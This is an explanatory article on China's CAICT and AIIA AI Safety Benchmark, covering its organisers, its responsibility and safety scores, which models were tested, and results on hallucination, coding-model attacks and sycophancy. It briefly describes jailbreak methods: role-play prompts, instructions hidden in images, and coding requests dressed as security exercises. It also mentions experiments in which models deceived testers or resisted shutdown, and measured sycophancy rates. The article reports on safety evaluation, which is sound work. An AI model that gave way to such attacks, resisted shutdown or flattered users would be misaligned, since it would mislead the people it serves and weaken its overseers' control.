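# The CAICT and AIIA AI Safety Benchmark: participating firms and published results since 2024

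## Who runs the benchmark, what it tests and how it scores models

The AI Safety Benchmark tests whether AI models give harmful, illegal or otherwise unacceptable answers. Two Chinese organisations run it. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) is a CAICT-led body of companies and research institutions. They published their first results in April 2024 and have since run further rounds of tests, publishing results for each. Most of the models come from Chinese developers. The organisers usually name the models in a round but don't say which score belongs to which.

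A benchmark here is a set of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers, so that testers can compare many models on the same questions.

### A research institute and its industry alliance

CAICT is a research institute with close ties to government. Its experts often publish articles that set out the ministry's view of a technology, and they contribute to policy and legislation, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of Chinese institutions whose work resembles that of the British and American AI safety institutes. CAICT has evaluated other organisations' AI systems since 2018. The social enterprise Concordia AI describes it in the newsletter AI Safety in China as central to national AI standards, safety evaluations and Chinese companies' safety commitments. The country's lead AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China, not CAICT.

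AIIA dates from October 2017. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, led the group of institutions that founded it, as the Georgetown University research centre CSET recounts in CSET's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*. Most of the industry members that CSET examined were large companies with many lines of business, and a sizeable minority, mainly startups and small firms, worked on AI alone. By November 2024 the alliance had 1,102 members and 36 working groups and committees, according to SESEC's *Standardization at China Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA)* (2024). (SESEC is a European project that posts a standards expert in China.)

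CAICT and AIIA have overlapping leadership. CAICT hosts AIIA's secretariat, and its president, Yu Xiaohui, is also AIIA's secretary-general, according to the Chinese cybersecurity site Secrss (2025). Wang Jiangping, a former vice minister of CAICT's parent ministry, chairs AIIA's strategic committee, according to SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026). Staff of the two organisations also often work on the same projects. CAICT's partner for the benchmark is AIIA's safety governance committee, which in late 2024 was also drafting security requirements for AI agent platforms and for models used by banks and other financial firms.

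The benchmark is partly an industry project. In one passage of its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2025), a report on AI safety governance issued in January 2026, CAICT credits AIIA with launching the benchmark. In another, it says it launched the benchmark itself, through AIIA and jointly with more than 30 organisations, which it does not list. Companies also help write other safety tests. For example, researchers from both Alibaba and CAICT contributed to *Chinese SafetyQA* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of factual knowledge about safety.

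Jeff Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, argues in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) that working with AIIA helps CAICT get companies to take part, and that this is one reason the benchmark has been updated more regularly than its Chinese rivals. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* reports several experts' view that firms join CAICT's evaluations because a good score helps them sell their products.

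A developer under test may belong to the alliance that organises the test, and an organiser that relies on its members' goodwill has some reason not to embarrass them individually. This is a reason to read the results carefully, but it doesn't prove that the tests are lenient, and CAICT has published unflattering findings. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) count CAICT among the Chinese institutions that have done substantial work on safety evaluation, but add that the quality and nature of these evaluations are sometimes unclear.

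### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. English-speaking specialists usually separate the two, using "safety" for harm that a system causes and "security" for protection against people who attack it or steal from it. Ding translates *anquan* as "safety/security", as in the title of ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. In 2025, CAICT and its partners translated it as "Security and Safety" in the official English title of a set of voluntary commitments. AIIA's committee is called the Safety Governance Committee in some English documents and the Security Governance Committee in others.

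The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which helps explain why the benchmark is so broad. It covers sexist remarks, leaked company secrets, insecure code and politically unacceptable answers. According to a summary by AI Safety in China, CAICT found in a November 2025 report that Chinese and foreign tests use similar methods but cover different subjects. Foreign evaluators tend to stress malicious intentions and the risks of the most advanced models, while Chinese evaluators put more weight on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values.

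### What the 2024 tests covered

As of August 2024, the questions fell into three areas. The widest, social ethics, covered bias and discrimination, mental and physical health, insults and hatred, and public order and morality. A question meant to elicit a demeaning generalisation about women would belong here. Another area, data security, covered personal privacy and corporate confidentiality. A typical question there would ask for somebody's identity number.

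The third area, which the organisers named "bottom lines and red lines", consisted of illegal content and politically sensitive content. Questions from a different Chinese test give an idea of what political items can look like. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes sample questions, sold as a supplement to a Chinese AI safety standard, that test whether a model recognises advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. CAICT's own questions may be milder or harsher, but these samples show that a Chinese safety test can fail an answer that a developer elsewhere would consider harmless.

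Social ethics also had a subcategory called "AI consciousness", with two items: "appeals for rights" and "anti-human inclinations". These come closest to the worry that an advanced AI system might escape human control. It is unclear exactly what they measure, but *Chinese AISI Counterparts* suggests that the first may record how often a model asks for rights or personhood and the second how often it expresses hostility to people. The purpose is also unclear. The organisers might treat such output as a sign of what the model would actually do, or they might only want to stop users from believing that a chatbot has wishes of its own.

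The item "appeals for rights" may be a typing error for something like "power-seeking". The Chinese words for "rights" and "power" sound the same, *quanli*, and differ by one character in writing, and CAICT's graphic contained at least two other obvious typing errors. Ding translated the item as "Appeal for power" in ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, his 2025 review of three Chinese safety benchmarks. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* favors "rights", because Chinese legal scholars have used the same phrase for AI systems that ask humans to grant them rights. That seems the better reading, though it makes the item weaker evidence of concern about loss of control than the other translation would.

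Until August 2024 the benchmark mostly tested how a model responds to direct questions. That month the organisers added attack methods, which are ways of presenting a request so that a model complies when it would normally refuse. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker inserts instructions into the text the model is processing, and a jailbreak is any wording that gets a model past its own restrictions. The addition brought the benchmark closer to the security sense of *anquan*, because a model can behave well with ordinary users and still fail under deliberate attack.

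### A larger question bank and a new framework

The benchmark has grown considerably, according to the organisers' figures. In 2024 it had 400,000 Chinese-language questions across text, images and video. CAICT's January 2026 report lists over one million items of test data, more than 20 attack methods and more than 30 types of safety problem, still under the same three broad areas.

The two totals may not count the same thing. CAICT does not explain how it counts, and one question combined with ten attack methods could count as ten items. A test can also use only a small part of the bank. The first round used 7,343 questions, under 2% of the 2024 total.

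In 2025 CAICT reorganised the tests into what it calls framework 2.0, which has five areas: content, protection, application, scenario and frontier. Its report does not define each area in the text. "Content" presumably continues the older questions about what a model may say, and "protection" those about its resistance to attack. The other three seem to address gaps that CAICT describes elsewhere in the report. It says the industry has too few specialised tests for sensitive fields such as finance and medicine, which would fit under "application" or "scenario". It also discusses experiments in which advanced models deceived their testers or resisted being shut down, which would fit under "frontier". The framework alone does not show how far CAICT has turned each area into actual tests.

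These five areas differ from the five headings that, according to ChinAI, CAICT used to group the tests when it invited companies to register for its 2026 assessments. Those headings included AI platforms and AI infrastructure.

### The responsibility score and the safety score

For the first round the organisers reported two scores, which AIIA explained in a question-and-answer notice in April 2024. The responsibility score is the share of questions that a model answers accurately and appropriately. The safety score is the share that it either answers accurately and appropriately or refuses to answer. In symbols, if a model faces *N* questions, answers *A* of them well and refuses *R*:

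responsibility score = *A* / *N*

safety score = (*A* + *R*) / *N*

Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions, answers 700 well, refuses 200 and answers 100 harmfully. Its responsibility score is 70%. Its safety score, which also counts the refusals, is 90%. The table compares this model with two extreme cases.

| Model's behaviour | Answered well | Refused | Answered harmfully | Responsibility score | Safety score |
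|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 700 | 200 | 100 | 70% | 90% |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Never refuses | 900 | 0 | 100 | 90% | 90% |

The safety score rewards a model for avoiding bad answers, even by refusing, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score but be useless. The responsibility score rewards only good answers. A developer could easily raise the safety score by training a model to refuse more often, but every good answer lost this way would lower the responsibility score.

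The two scores are much more informative together than apart. The safety score is never lower than the other, and the gap between them is the refusal rate, which is 20 percentage points for the mixed model and zero for the one that never refuses. Subtracting the safety score from 100% gives the share of bad answers, here 10%. These answers may not all be dangerous, because an inaccurate answer also fails under the definition.

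A flat refusal to help with a crime adds nothing to a model's responsibility score, even when refusing is right. To score on both measures, the model presumably also has to say something useful, such as explaining the danger or pointing a distressed user towards help. A low responsibility score could therefore mean that a model is too cautious with harmless questions or that it refuses harmful ones without adding anything useful, and the two scores do not distinguish these cases.

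### Fangsheng and FactTesting

CAICT's general evaluation platform, Fangsheng, assesses safety, capabilities, and the maturity of applications and services. It is named after the earliest standardised measure in Chinese history and appears to be the third version of a system that CAICT launched under another name in 2022. In a 2024 report, CAICT listed support for regulators as one of the platform's four main purposes. It also compared the hidden risks of AI to a "sword of Damocles" and cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's fear that AI could take over from humanity.

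According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, the AI Safety Benchmark began as a separate publication and then became Fangsheng's safety component. It kept its own name. SESEC still listed the two separately in November 2024, and CAICT still used the name "AI Safety Benchmark" in January 2026. Fangsheng had 260 datasets and 5.5 million test entries in late 2024, but these totals cover the whole platform, and safety is only one of its subjects.

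By March 2024, CAICT had evaluated more than 60 models from more than 30 organisations, including Baidu, Huawei and the startups Zhipu and MiniMax. CAICT was therefore already established as an evaluator in the industry before the safety benchmark produced its first results the next month, but this is not evidence that Baidu or Huawei submitted a model for that benchmark.

FactTesting is a separate AIIA benchmark that measures what models can do, so its results are not safety results. Despite its name, it is not part of the AI Safety Benchmark's later tests for hallucination, meaning output that contradicts known facts or material the user supplied.

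## The 2024 rounds: whose models were tested and what was found

A company can enter a model in the AI Safety Benchmark by registering or submitting it for a round. CAICT and AIIA can also test a company's model without the company entering it. A company can also help set up the benchmark, for example by working on its questions, without having a model in the test. Evidence of one kind of involvement is therefore not evidence of another.

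### Entering, being tested and helping to set up

Most of the evidence for 2024 concerns testing. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* and a 2025 review of the benchmark in ChinAI together name nine models that the organisers tested that year, but neither documents a developer entering any of them.

The organisers can often test a model without its developer's help. Many developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with enough computing power can download these and run the model. Other models run only on the developer's servers, but outsiders can often send them questions through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The University of Hong Kong's business school (2024) used APIs for all 14 models in its January 2024 evaluation of how language models perform in Chinese.

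It is less clear which companies helped set up the benchmark, because CAICT credits more than 30 organisations without listing them. The best-documented partner is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research institute. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, CAICT worked with BAAI, Tianjin University and a state laboratory for cognitive intelligence to publish Fangsheng, the platform that later absorbed the safety benchmark. BAAI also developed a model in the first safety round, but its work on Fangsheng doesn't show that it worked on the safety questions.

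Several other developers had ties to CAICT before the first round. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, and CAICT jointly wrote a December 2023 report on the trustworthiness of large models. The report lists Ant Group, Alibaba, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu as its main contributors. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, another government-backed developer, had set up a joint centre with CAICT to promote the development of large models. These ties make it more plausible that the developers would cooperate with a CAICT test, but they do not show that any of them entered a model.

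The Shanghai AI Laboratory leads a similar-sounding safety evaluations working group that has no documented role in the benchmark. The group is under the China Cyberspace Security Association, whose members include Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, SenseTime and the security company 360. The Cyberspace Administration of China, not CAICT's parent ministry, manages the association.

### The first round: eight models

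CAICT released the first results on 10 April 2024, in a post on the Chinese messaging platform WeChat. *First results from CAICT’s AI Safety Benchmark* (Ding, 2024) covered the release for English-speaking readers on 15 April, and AIIA published its question-and-answer notice a week after CAICT’s post. The organisers had tested eight language models. The table gives the size of each in parameters (roughly the number of weights).

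| Developer | Model | Parameters | Could outsiders download the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen1.5 | 72 billion | Yes |
| 360 | 360gpt-pro | 70 billion | No |
| Zhipu | ChatGLM3 | 6 billion | Yes |
| Baichuan | Baichuan | 13 billion | Yes |
| SenseTime | SenseChat-32K | 70 billion | No |
| BAAI | AquilaChat2 | 7 billion | Yes |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | InternLM | 20 billion | Yes |
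| Meta | Llama2 | 13 billion | Yes |

Seven of the eight developers are Chinese. The exception is Meta, an American company. Its inclusion is the best reason not to treat the table as a list of entrants, because Llama2 was publicly available to download and there is no sign that Meta took part. Ding later referred in ChinAI to the developers who "participated" in the round, which is accurate only if having a model tested counts as participating.

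The same caution applies to Alibaba, Zhipu, Baichuan, BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Any of them may have submitted its model, but the organisers did not need it to. The case that 360 and SenseTime cooperated is somewhat stronger, because the organisers could not simply download their models. It is still not strong, because the Hong Kong evaluation had accessed other models from both companies through APIs three months earlier.

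The eight models are also hard to compare fairly because the largest has twelve times as many parameters as the smallest, and a small model may misunderstand a question that a large one handles well. Part of any difference in scores could also come from filters if CAICT tested some models through APIs and ran others itself. Companies that host a model often add filters that block some requests or answers, while a downloaded model comes without them. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* does not say how CAICT accessed each model.

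Llama2 had a further handicap, because CAICT's questions are in Chinese and the Hong Kong researchers found that Llama models had difficulty answering directly in Chinese. They replaced Llama2 with a version that a Baidu team had adapted for Chinese. CAICT lists only "Llama2 (13B)", which suggests that it tested Meta's original. If so, a poor score might reflect weak Chinese more than weak safeguards. In any case, one American model of modest size would be a weak basis for comparing American with Chinese AI.

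### What the first round asked

The round used 7,343 questions in 12 categories, which *Chinese AISI Counterparts* lists:

- personally identifiable information
- corporate confidentiality
- intellectual property
- ethnic bias
- religious bias
- gender bias
- psychological pressure
- public order and morality
- pornographic content
- violent content
- dangerous chemicals
- anti-human tendencies

Most of these categories cover offensive or illegal content and leaked information, which are common problems with public chatbots. The category on dangerous chemicals is closer to the concern that AI could help someone cause serious physical harm, though its name doesn't show whether the questions were about household poisons or chemical weapons. Only "anti-human tendencies" relates to the risk that a model might act against people.

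The first-round test was narrower than the framework behind it. CAICT's April announcement included "appeals for rights", which is not one of the test's 12 categories. None of the 12 is explicitly political, though some political questions may have come under "public order and morality". By August the organisers listed politically sensitive content as a separate subject, so the first round may not have covered everything in the benchmark's later descriptions.

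There were enough questions to separate the models by overall score. If two models each scored about 90% and the questions were a fair sample of the whole bank, a gap of more than about one percentage point between them would be unlikely to arise by chance. Results for single categories would be less precise. An even split would put about 612 questions in each category, and the gap would have to be more than three points. Grading is a bigger source of uncertainty, because a person or program had to decide whether each answer was "accurate and appropriate", and graders can easily disagree about a question on public morality.

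The organisers gave each model a responsibility score and a safety score, which treat refusals differently, but did not say which scores belonged to which model. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* explains the two scores but gives no figures, not even the highest and lowest. It therefore shows whose models CAICT tested and on what subjects, but not how well the eight models did, or whether they tended to fail by refusing too much or by giving harmful answers.

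### Baidu's absence

Baidu is the most notable company missing from the first round. It was one of China's leading AI developers, and its ERNIE-Bot 4.0 was available through an API by January 2024, when the Hong Kong researchers tested it. CAICT could presumably have used the API too.

A poor relationship with CAICT is an unlikely explanation. Baidu had contributed to CAICT's report with SenseTime, and it was willing to have CAICT evaluate a product. In March 2024, a month before the first safety results, Baidu's cloud business announced that it had received the highest level in a CAICT assessment of how its product used large models for knowledge management. That assessment was part of a separate CAICT programme, "Trustworthy AI", and the announcement was about how useful the product was.

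Baidu may be absent partly because the organisers preferred models they could download. Six of the eight were downloadable, and Baidu's leading model was not. But 360gpt-pro and SenseChat-32K were not downloadable either, so this preference would not fully explain the omission. CAICT's first round also omitted iFlytek, a Chinese speech and AI company, and the startup MiniMax, both of which had models in the Hong Kong evaluation. With only eight places, some well-known developers were bound to be missing, so Baidu's absence is little evidence of how safe its models are.

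Baidu's models may have appeared later in 2024, but neither *Chinese AISI Counterparts* nor ChinAI's review contains evidence that Baidu entered a model or that the organisers tested one. Both sources lack model lists for the second and third rounds, and they name only one of the 16 models in the fourth. According to ChinAI, the 15 models for which CAICT published risk levels in July 2025 all came from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. Baidu has a named result in FactTesting, but not in the safety benchmark.

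### The second round: red lines and social ethics

CAICT released the second round's results on 30 July 2024. Wei Kai, who directs its AI research institute, had described the round earlier that month at a forum in Shanghai. According to Concordia AI (2024), which hosted the forum, Wei said the benchmark assessed red lines or bottom lines in the development and use of AI and also focused on societal ethics.

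In CAICT's benchmark, the "red lines" heading covers illegal and politically sensitive content. At an international forum on advanced AI, the term could also suggest limits on dangerous abilities, such as a system copying itself without permission, and another speaker there used it in connection with AI systems that evolve on their own. The organisers had previously called the benchmark category "content security", a more modest and arguably clearer name. They also renamed "science and technology ethics" as "social ethics". The new names alone are not evidence that the questions had changed.

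The models tested in this round, their scores and the organisers' main finding are unknown. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites the July announcement only for the benchmark's categories. CAICT may have published the other details without English-language sources reporting them, so their absence is not evidence that the organisers kept the list secret. Without the list, it is unclear whether the same eight models were tested again. If the organisers replaced two or three of them, a change in the average score could reflect the new selection.

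### The third round: a call for models

On 16 August 2024 CAICT announced that the third round was about to begin and that it was recruiting models. This is the clearest evidence from 2024 that developers could submit their own models. The organisers might have chosen every model themselves before that date, but developers may have entered at least some of the models after it.

Developers had some reason to respond. According to Concordia AI, Wei had argued at the Shanghai forum that independent testers provide a public good that can lower the cost of safety work for industry. CAICT could offer a large set of test questions and staff who specialise in attacking models, either of which a small company might not be able to afford. But recruitment can also skew a sample, because developers that expect to do badly have reason to stay away and those that take part can choose which model to submit.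 If CAICT relied on volunteers, the results could make the industry look safer than it was. This problem would be smaller if CAICT also added downloadable models of its own choosing.

The August announcement also introduced the attack methods. In the first round, a tester might have asked directly how to make a dangerous chemical. With these methods, the tester might put the same request inside a story or tell the model to play a character with no rules.

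Accounts differ on when CAICT began testing safeguards against adversarial attacks. In 2026 Ding wrote in ChinAI that CAICT's first batch of tests in 2024 had covered them, including safeguards against prompt injection. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, written in 2024 and citing the individual announcements, presents the attack methods as an addition in August. The earlier and more detailed account is probably right, and Ding's "first batch" may refer loosely to all the 2024 tests.

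For the third round, the two sources describe only a call for models and a change in method. Neither names the companies or models that took part or reports a result. Ding wrote in 2025 that CAICT released new results every quarter, which implies that it published some for this round too.

### The fourth round: attacks on 16 models

The fourth round tested seven language models and nine multimodal models, which can process images or other media as well as text. Ding describes the round briefly in ChinAI and gives no release date. The organisers tested the models against attack methods including prompt injection, and again did not attribute scores to companies.

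Multimodal models can be attacked through images as well as text. A model may accept instructions written inside a picture that it would reject as text, and a harmless question can become harmful when it refers to a particular image. Including nine of these models extended the benchmark well beyond the text-only models of the first round, although Ding does not say which attacks involved images.

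Ding names only one of the 16 models, DeepSeek-VL-Chat, a multimodal model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek had published the model's weights, so the organisers could have tested it without the company's involvement. It therefore counts as a tested model, not a documented entrant. Ding does not identify the developers of the other 15 models or give an overall finding, such as how often the attacks succeeded or whether the multimodal models were easier to attack than the language models.

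The missing figures would be hard to compare with April's even if they were available, because the organisers had doubled the number of models, added a new type of model and made the test adversarial. Scores in the fourth round could be lower simply because the test was harder, even if Chinese models had become safer over the year.

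## The 2025 and 2026 rounds: hallucination, coding models and open registration

The 2024 rounds mixed many subjects, while the known results from 2025 onwards each cover only one. CAICT tested models for hallucination in early 2025, tested coding models that July, and in 2026 tested for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In 2026 it also invited companies to register for a broader set of assessments, which may not be part of the benchmark.

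### Hallucination in early 2025

CAICT published its results for the first quarter of 2025 on 8 May. According to ChinAI, they covered only hallucination. ChinAI does not list the models tested or their hallucination rates, so it is unclear whether any models from the 2024 rounds were tested again.

Hallucination is a safety problem because people act on models' output. CAICT warned in its January 2026 report that a model's bad medical advice could endanger a patient's life. The report distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. A factual hallucination contradicts the real world, as when a model cites a court case that doesn't exist. A faithfulness hallucination contradicts the user's input or the model's own earlier output, as when a summary of a contract with a 30-day notice period gives the period as 60 days. A summary that repeats a false claim from the original document is faithful but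 factually wrong.

To check for factual errors, CAICT recommends comparing a model's output with authoritative sources or a database of standard answers. For faithfulness errors, it recommends looking for contradictions with the user's input and the earlier conversation, and judging whether the model understood what the user wanted. That last judgement depends more on the grader's discretion. CAICT offers this as general advice to developers, so its own test may have worked differently.

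Shi Lin, who heads the department for safety and embodied AI at CAICT's AI research institute, told a seminar held by the Chinese newspaper Global Times that hallucination arises from the way a model builds an answer, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. If it chooses a wrong one, it cannot detect the error and continues from it. Shi also described a third kind of hallucination, a mismatch between media, such as between a written description and the picture a model generates from it.

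In the January 2026 report, CAICT said that, overall, language models hallucinated in more than 10% of their output and multimodal models in more than 30%. It credited these figures to tests by its AI research institute but did not name the models or give the test dates.

Both figures are minimums, so "above 10%" could mean 11% or 50%. If CAICT chose questions that models tend to get wrong, a chatbot's error rate in everyday use could be much lower. The gap between the two figures could arise because multimodal models can misread pictures as well as get facts wrong, or because CAICT gave them harder questions. A model that declines to answer when it is unsure will hallucinate less, but CAICT does not say how it counted refusals.

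The report also argues that models often become less factually accurate as they get better at tasks such as mathematical reasoning and coding. CAICT cannot show this from two minimum rates and would need to compare older and newer models on the same questions.

A chart in a slide version of CAICT's report may show results from the first-quarter round of 2025. All fifteen models in the chart had hallucination rates above 10%, and the rates varied widely, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*. Ding connects the chart with the AI Safety Benchmark but does not say which round it shows. The first-quarter round is the most likely source because no other round is known to have tested hallucination, but CAICT could have run another hallucination test later that year, before it finished the report.

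### Coding models in July 2025

CAICT's July 2025 coding test also covered 15 models, though there is no sign they were the same ones. Nine came from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Zhipu's GLM series and two from DeepSeek, according to ChinAI. All three developers publish the weights of many of their models, so, as in the first round, the list is not evidence that any developer entered.

In its January 2026 report, CAICT describes its test set for coding models and names the test as part of the AI Safety Benchmark. CAICT gives no date, but it presumably used this set in July. The testers turned code fragments from real open-source projects into risky samples, then applied attack methods to produce malicious instructions. For example, a tester might show a model part of a real login page and ask it to add code that secretly copies users' passwords, supposedly for a security exercise.

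The set contains more than 15,000 items and covers nine programming languages, 14 functional scenarios and 13 attack methods. If the items were spread evenly, each of the 1,638 combinations of language, scenario and attack would have about nine. The full set is large enough to compare attack methods overall, but nine items are too few to say much about how a model handles one attack in one language and scenario.

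A poor result on this test would mostly mean that a model writes harmful code when someone manipulates it. Coding models can also leave security holes in ordinary programs by mistake, which affects users who mean no harm. CAICT's description does not make clear whether the test covered such mistakes.

CAICT rated one model "controllable risk" (apparently the lowest level), three low risk, nine medium risk and two high risk. Eleven of the 15 were at medium or high risk, an unflattering result for three of China's best-known developers.

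How serious a medium-risk rating is depends on where CAICT drew the lines between levels, which neither ChinAI nor the January report explains. The levels could reflect how often the attacks succeeded, how much damage the resulting code could do, or both. Attacks might have succeeded against a medium-risk model one time in twenty or half the time.

ChinAI's summary gives the number of models at each risk level but doesn't name them. Only four of the 15 models were below medium risk, so at least five of Alibaba's nine models and at least two of the six from Zhipu and DeepSeek were at medium or high risk. This doesn't show that Alibaba's models were worse than its rivals', because Alibaba had more models in the test than the other two companies combined. Models in one series tend to share training data and methods, and therefore weaknesses, so 15 models from three developers are less representative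 of the Chinese industry than 15 models from 15 developers would be.

### Two findings about reasoning models

A safety research report that CAICT published in November 2025 contains two further findings about reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. It is unclear whether either finding came from a round of the benchmark.

The first concerns DeepSeek's R1. CAICT and Ant Group, a financial technology company affiliated with Alibaba, tested the version with 671 billion parameters. According to ChinAI, they found that 6% of the model's reasoning processes involved sensitive categories, which CAICT called a "new type of content security risk". The risk is new because the intermediate steps can contain material that the final answer leaves out. A filter that checks only answers would miss this material, and many chatbots show the steps to users.

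The 6% figure is hard to judge because ChinAI does not describe the test questions or define the sensitive categories, which in a Chinese test could include politics as well as crime and violence. If the questions were mainly about sensitive subjects, some sensitive reasoning was almost inevitable, since reasoning about why to refuse a request usually has to mention what is wrong with it. The same rate on everyday questions would be more worrying.

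Companies can also take part in CAICT's work as testers, as Ant did in this test when it helped assess another company's model.

CAICT also found that a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content at a rate 200% higher, or three times as high, under "inducement attacks", in which the tester tries to coax a model into misbehaving. CAICT did not name the model.

The importance of a tripling depends on the starting rate. A rise from 0.1% to 0.3% would mean that nearly all attacks still fail, while a rise from 20% to 60% would mean that most succeed. The starting rate could have been anything up to a third, since the tripled rate cannot exceed 100%. It is also unclear what CAICT compared. The natural reading is that it tested the same model with and without attacks, in which case some increase is expected because the attacks are designed to produce one.

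Ding also highlights a weakness in R1 that researchers at Peking University found. A short prompt about the distance between two paths in a tree (a branching structure in mathematics) could make the model reason without stopping. Random characters could have the same effect. An endless answer may contain nothing offensive, but it ties up computing power, so an attacker could use such prompts to slow down a service or raise its costs.

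### The 2026 registration scheme

In early 2026 CAICT invited Chinese companies to register for its first batch of AI safety assessments of the year. It planned to run the tests in June and July, then issue certificates and publish the results. The assessments fall into five categories, and ChinAI highlights one test from each.

| Category | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Internal safety of AI | Safety of coding models |
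| AI platforms | Trustworthiness of platforms for developing large models |
| AI applications | Safety of AI smartphones |
| Use of AI for safety and security | Automated security tests involving AI agents |
| AI infrastructure | "AI coding autonomy rate" |

Only the test of coding models clearly continues an earlier part of the benchmark. The other tests assess phones, development platforms and other products, and would often require the developer's cooperation. The "AI coding autonomy rate" may measure how independently an AI system can write code. But if the original uses the Chinese word *zizhu*, which can mean "autonomous" or "developed in-house", it may instead measure how much of a product's code is the company's own.

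Registration makes it possible to identify companies that entered, which was rarely possible for the earlier rounds. It also risks a skewed sample, as the 2024 call for models did, so a high pass rate would be weak evidence about products whose makers did not enter.

Ding presents the scheme as a continuation of the AI Safety Benchmark, but CAICT's own view is not documented and may differ. Certificates suit a programme that approves individual products, whereas the benchmark compares models and usually keeps their scores anonymous. CAICT also used the name "AI Safety Benchmark", with a quarterly label, for a separate test whose results it published in November 2026. The registration scheme and the benchmark are more likely related programmes that run side by side, with some overlap in what they test.

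The outcome of the June and July tests is also unclear. CAICT announced results from two similar-looking assessments later in the year, but neither has a documented connection to those tests.

One was an assessment of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. On 8 July 2026, at a Beijing forum run by the Internet Society of China and CAICT, the Chinese AI company Unisound received recognition for an agent that had passed CAICT's first security assessment of its kind. The product, Shouya Claw, is meant for companies and government bodies, and can operate several of a customer's business systems with the user's permission. In its publicity, Unisound lists some of the safeguards, including a complete record of the agent's actions and a restricted environment for running them, but gives no score or failure rate. The date also makes a connection with the batch less likely,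 because CAICT had planned to continue testing until the end of July.

The other assessment tested agents that search for software vulnerabilities. CAICT published its first results in late October, and Tulongfeng, a system from the security company 360, was the first in the country to pass, according to Sina's *中国信通院发布AI漏洞挖掘能力标尺，360图龙锋全国首个通过评估* (2026). CAICT's 12 requirements cover the range of targets, task complexity, degree of automation and accuracy of findings. They measure how well a system finds weaknesses, which is useful to both defenders and attackers. Passing does not show that the system is safe, for example that it would refuse to help a criminal.

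### Sycophancy in late 2026

The most recent known round of the benchmark is for the third quarter of 2026. CAICT published the results on 5 November, about five weeks after the quarter ended, a similar delay to that for the first-quarter results in 2025. The quarterly label suggests that there were other rounds between July 2025 and this one, but their subjects and results are unclear.

The round tested 26 models, more than any earlier round whose size is known. It examined whether a model could keep to the facts, its own judgement and its principles, according to TMTPost's *AI Safety Benchmark大模型迎合谄媚风险测试2026 Q3版结果发布*. A typical test might have a user insist on a wrong answer to a sum, or ask for praise of an obviously reckless investment. CAICT also drew on a 2026 framework for evaluating AI safety in industry and information technology, which its parent ministry oversees.

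On average, the models were sycophantic in 9.4% of cases, presumably meaning test cases. The worst model had a rate of 25.5%. TMTPost's figures show how the rates were distributed, but it does not name any of the models.

| Sycophancy rate | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 11 |
| 5% to 10% | 1 |
| 10% to 15% | 8 |
| 15% or more | 6 |

Rates varied widely around the 9.4% average. Eleven models rarely gave in to the user, with rates below 5%, which shows that current methods can achieve a low rate. One model was between 5% and 10%, and the other 14 were above 10%. Given the overall average, those 14 must have averaged between about 13% and 17%. The gap between the groups could reflect differences in training, or the weaker group could consist largely of smaller or older models. Knowing the models' names would help to explain the gap.

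A low rate is not always a good sign, because a model should change its answer when the user is right. If the user were wrong in every test case, a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score, even though it would also reject valid corrections. CAICT could guard against this by including cases in which the user correctly points out an error, but TMTPost does not report whether it did.

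## How results were announced and what was withheld

A benchmark's organisers can disclose a round at four levels. They can publish the test areas (the subjects of the questions) or name the models they tested. They can also publish scores without names, for example as an average or a list, or scores with names. Only the last level lets a buyer look up a particular product's score.

A release can skip a level, because the organisers can publish anonymous scores without listing the models. The table places the known releases on the four levels. "Unknown" means that coverage of the release is not enough to tell, and CAICT's original posts may contain more.

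| Release | Test areas | Names of tested models | Scores without names | Scores with names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Yes | All eight | Yes | No |
| July 2024 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | None known |
| Third quarter of 2024 | Attack methods, announced in advance | Unknown | Unknown | None known |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | Yes | At least one of 16 | Apparently | None known |
| May 2025, hallucination | Yes | Unknown | Probably | None known |
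| July 2025, coding | Yes | Developers and model series | Yes, as risk levels | None known |
| November 2026, sycophancy | Yes | Unknown | Yes | None known |

No round is known to have reached the fourth level. CAICT does sometimes name the model behind a poor result, though. In its November 2025 research report, it named DeepSeek's R1 in the finding about sensitive reasoning, but not the model whose harmful output tripled under attack. It is unclear why CAICT treated the two differently. In his ChinAI summary, Jeffrey Ding says that most of the report's results are anonymised.

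CAICT kept the coding test scores anonymous but broke down the results of the two high-risk models test by test. Developers can learn more about what goes wrong from this breakdown than from an overall rating.

### WeChat posts, reports and plenary meetings

The organisers announced the 2024 rounds mainly on WeChat, across several accounts. According to the references in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, CAICT posted the results of 10 April and 30 July 2024 on its main account and the August call for models on a separate account for AI safety governance. AIIA's account carried the notice that explained the two scores. That notice came out a week after the April results, so someone who read only the results post could easily have missed it.

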